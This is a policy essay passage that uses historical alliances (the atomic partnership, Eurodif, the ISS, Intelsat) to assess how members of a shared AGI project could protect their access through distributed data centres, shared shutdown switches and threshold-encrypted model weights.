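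The resulting 1958 agreement is still in force and covers nuclear materials and equipment as well as information. *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024) calls it the United States' most comprehensive agreement of its kind. Pollard (2025), a British defence minister, told Parliament in *USA* that it no longer needs renewal every ten years. The partnership took twelve years to recover from the cut-off, and by then Britain had its own bombs. An ally that lost access to AGI might have much less time to catch up.

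### Iran's stake in Eurodif

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build Eurodif's enrichment plant. The loan gave Iran the right to buy 10% of the output, and Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment (Arms Control Association, *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*). Iran also had an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, because it held 40% of Sofidif, a company that held 25% of Eurodif (Federation of American Scientists, *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*).

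The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government did not want nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the contract and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back, while French companies claimed compensation for cancelled orders. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) reports the French litigation over whether the companies could freeze the loan repayments that France owed Iran. French officials hoped that a settlement would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. France agreed to a first repayment of $330 million, and the two governments sent the rest to arbitration (MEES's *Financial and Banking News*).

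By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear fuel after all. French newspapers reported that its foreign minister came to Paris to complete the settlement and asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. The signing did not take place (Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*). France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. The final settlement, at the end of 1991, brought the total repaid to Iran to $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so Iran recovered roughly 60% of the loan's original value. Iran kept its shares but never received any uranium from Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take uranium.

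Iran broke the contract first, and France had good reason for caution in 1991, when Iran had no working nuclear power station that needed the fuel. But the outcome shows that a shareholding does little to guarantee a member access to the product. Eurodif operated under French law alone, and only France had the technology. Iran could pursue a debt through courts and diplomacy, but no court gave it fuel. Iran has since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

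An AI project with central hosting would put its members in much the same position. Some founders will fear that the host might cut them off unfairly, and others will fear that a member's government might be taken over by people nobody wants to have the model. No access rule can fully protect against both. The founders could at least take the decision away from the host by requiring the other members to vote before anyone loses service for political reasons.

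### Why the space station kept flying

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most of its cooperation with the West in space, including a joint Mars mission with ESA. The International Space Station continued because neither main partner could run it alone. The American side provides most of the electricity and holds the station steady with large gyroscopes. The Russian side has the main engines, which push the station back up as thin air slows it, and the thrusters that take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. The station would gradually have fallen without Russia, and the Russian modules could not have worked normally without American power. The two sides also fly each other's astronauts, so that both have trained people on board if one type of spacecraft is grounded.

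Russian officials said in July 2022 that their country would leave the International Space Station after 2024, but it stayed. In August 2025 the head of Russia's space agency, Dmitry Bakanov, still spoke of an end in 2028. Russia and the United States agreed in July 2026 to operate the station through 2030 and worked out a joint plan to wind it down late that year (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026)).

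Even that date may change. Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said in October that the partners were discussing 2032, although Russia still plans to start launching its own station in 2028 (Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026)). NASA sees no technical obstacle to flying after 2030, and Bakanov has suggested bringing the station down in 2031 or 2032, according to Говорит Москва's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*. The US Congress also favours 2032 or later. But worsening air leaks forced NASA astronauts to shelter briefly in June 2026 (Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026)). The leaks have strained relations between NASA and Roscosmos, which cannot separate and so must rely on each other's ageing equipment.

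Partners also look for ways to depend less on each other. American cargo ships have begun to raise the International Space Station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a craft that will push the station into the ocean when it is retired. The United States now needs the Russian engines less than it did in 2022, when the partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the partnership might not survive another crisis.

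### Why Intelsat's members let it go

Intelsat ended without a breach or a crisis. For more than a decade it had almost no competition in international satellite communications. Countries then launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over ordinary calls between the places they connected.

According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the richer members gradually lost interest. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices on busy routes between developed countries. Because its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, it had to make the same cuts for developing countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The richer members were helping to pay for a service they could now buy elsewhere. The United States had seen a political benefit in this during the Cold War, but it no longer needed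 to win over developing countries with satellite service after the Soviet Union collapsed.

American satellite companies also complained about competing with an organisation with treaty privileges. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company, which it did the following year. The telecommunications companies that had represented the members received shares, and a small intergovernmental body remained to check that the new company kept serving poorer countries.

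This was a good ending compared with the other cases. Members had alternatives, so none lost a service it depended on, and they had an asset they could value and divide. A joint AI project might lose its purpose the same way, perhaps within a few years, if private models became cheaper and better than its own.

A sale would be riskier for an AI project than for a satellite network that relays calls, however. The buyer would get the weights of models that governments might consider military assets, and possibly records of what their ministries had asked the models. Intelsat later passed to private investors and then to SES, a Luxembourg company, and few governments would accept a similar series of owners for a model with military value. The founding agreement should require members' consent to any sale of the weights, and the deletion of government records before the sale. Small members with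 no other supplier would also need a guaranteed period of service.

### Promises and physical dependence

The table compares the weaker partners' formal rights with what they controlled. The space station row covers both sides because each depended on the other.

| Case | What the agreement promised | What the partner controlled | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British-American atomic project | Collaboration until both sides ended it | Half of the new uranium ore | Cut off in 1946, some exchange in return for ore in 1948, full partnership in 1958 |
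| Eurodif | A tenth of the enriched uranium | Shares and a debt | Most of the money's value returned, but no uranium |
| Space station | Joint operation, with a year's notice to leave | Power on one side, engines on the other | Still flying in late 2026 |
| Intelsat | Satellite service and a vote | Ground stations, and later other ways to make calls | Orderly sale |

Physical control helped these partners more than promises did, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the promises to Britain were unusually weak. Two leaders made them in secret, and Congress had not approved them. A public treaty ratified by the Senate would have been much more embarrassing to break. It might still not have protected Britain, because American courts apply a newer act of Congress over a conflicting older treaty, but legislators would have known that they were breaking it.

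Leverage also depends on how long the dependence lasts. Britain's uranium gave it leverage only until the Americans had the ore, whereas the station needs the Russian engines every few weeks. Allies' contributions to an American-led AI project would differ in the same way. A chip works for years after delivery, even if the supplier and the buyer fall out. The Dutch machines that make advanced chips need spare parts and visiting engineers throughout their lives, so a promise of maintenance gives the Netherlands more lasting influence than a single large shipment. But that dependence would also give the United States a reason to find a substitute, as the Russian engines did.

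### Computers in several countries

MacAskill's plan for Forethought is meant to build physical dependence into an AGI project from the beginning. He worries that the United States might take over the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing power would therefore be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of which would have to agree to unlock them. Of these three measures, his draft treaty includes only the placement of half the computing power outside the United States.

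Dividing the facilities might have helped Britain most in 1946. A full-scale plant in Canada, out of reach of German bombers, would have left Britain and Canada with a source of bomb material and people who knew how to run the plant. Congress could still have cut them off by passing the Atomic Energy Act, but they could have carried on without American help. Building a second plant would have slowed the wartime programme, which is why the Quebec Agreement ruled out duplicate plants.

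This safeguard is already available for AI, since companies run data centres in many countries. However, it limits only how much the United States could seize inside the project, not what it has outside. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth in training costs assumed earlier, losing half the computers sets a developer back by about nine and a half months. Because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, an American government could make up that loss quickly by taking over private data centres, while the allies could not.

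The other members would at least keep half of the project's own computers, though these would be useful to them only if they could also use the model. Each member could also seize the computers on its own territory. Spreading the computers over nine countries reduces American control, but it lets eight more governments close a site or withhold it during a dispute.

### Shared off-switches

Britain's right to refuse use of the bomb was a kind of off-switch, but Britain had no means of enforcing it. If British officials had instead had a device that could shut down the American plants, they could have stopped further production, but not the use of bombs already in storage. The US Army guarded the plants and would have had a year between Japan's surrender and the Act to find and remove the device. Britain would have had to act during that year, while it was still negotiating and hoped for Truman's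 goodwill. A partner will hesitate to use such a switch until it is certain of a betrayal, and by then the switch may no longer work.

Shutting down a data centre remotely is easy if the people inside cooperate, but it is much harder to build a switch that works against the host government's wishes. Engineers could design chips that stop unless they regularly receive a coded permission from abroad, but a government that holds the chips can assign its best laboratories to disabling that mechanism. University researchers have already broken the chip protections that sealed copies of a model would rely on, so the allies should expect such a switch to delay a determined host rather than stop it.

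MacAskill does not say how many founders would have to act together to trigger a shutdown. If one were enough, any of the nine could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated argument, and so could a hacker who stole one government's codes. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown by refusing. The table shows the trade-off for numbers in between, assuming that each founder has a 5% chance each year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, independently of the others.

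| Founders needed for a shutdown | Yearly chance of a bad shutdown | Allies the United States must win over to prevent any shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | All 8 |
| 2 | 7% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6 |
| 4 | 0.06% | 5 |

Several allies might be angry about the same thing, so the true risks for three or four founders would be higher than if disputes were independent. Even so, going from one founder to three removes most of the danger of blackmail and still leaves the United States with six governments to persuade. The founders should also separate training from service, because stopping a training run costs money, but cutting off a model that hospitals and armed forces use every day could kill people.

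### Weights that no country can unlock alone

By 1946 thousands of people knew parts of how to make the bomb, so nobody could have kept that knowledge secret. This gave Britain some protection, because its scientists went home with what they had learned and used it to build their own weapon. Uranium ore came closest to being something the partners could use only together. It brought the Americans back to negotiate, but it could not have prevented the McMahon Act, because they already had bombs and enough ore to make more.

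The project could already encrypt a finished model and divide the key among its founders, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method hides the key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. With the right kind of curve, any six founders' points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five reveal nothing about it.

The weights are harder to protect when the model is in use, because the chips have to work with them in readable form, and during training they change constantly. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted or divided, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. A host could therefore copy a running model from its own machines unless the protected parts of the processors prevented it. MacAskill's example is a seizure just after the project creates AGI, when the model would probably be running.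 Even if the host failed to get the weights, the engineers on its territory would know how to train the model again, which might take a few months.

Divided keys can also cause the deadlock they are supposed to prevent. Four founders could refuse to unlock a model until the others lowered its price. If a dangerous fault appeared in a stored model that members relied on as a reserve, six governments, some of which might be in the middle of an election, would have to respond before anyone could repair it.

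Besides protecting against the United States, the rule would let six of the country's eight allies unlock the model without the American piece and run it on the half of the computers outside American territory. An American government would probably notice this and demand that its piece be essential. Neither side could then unlock the model without the other, which is the closest an AI project could come to the mutual dependence of the space station partners. If each member also held an unlocked copy of an older model, essential services could keep running while the members negotiated.
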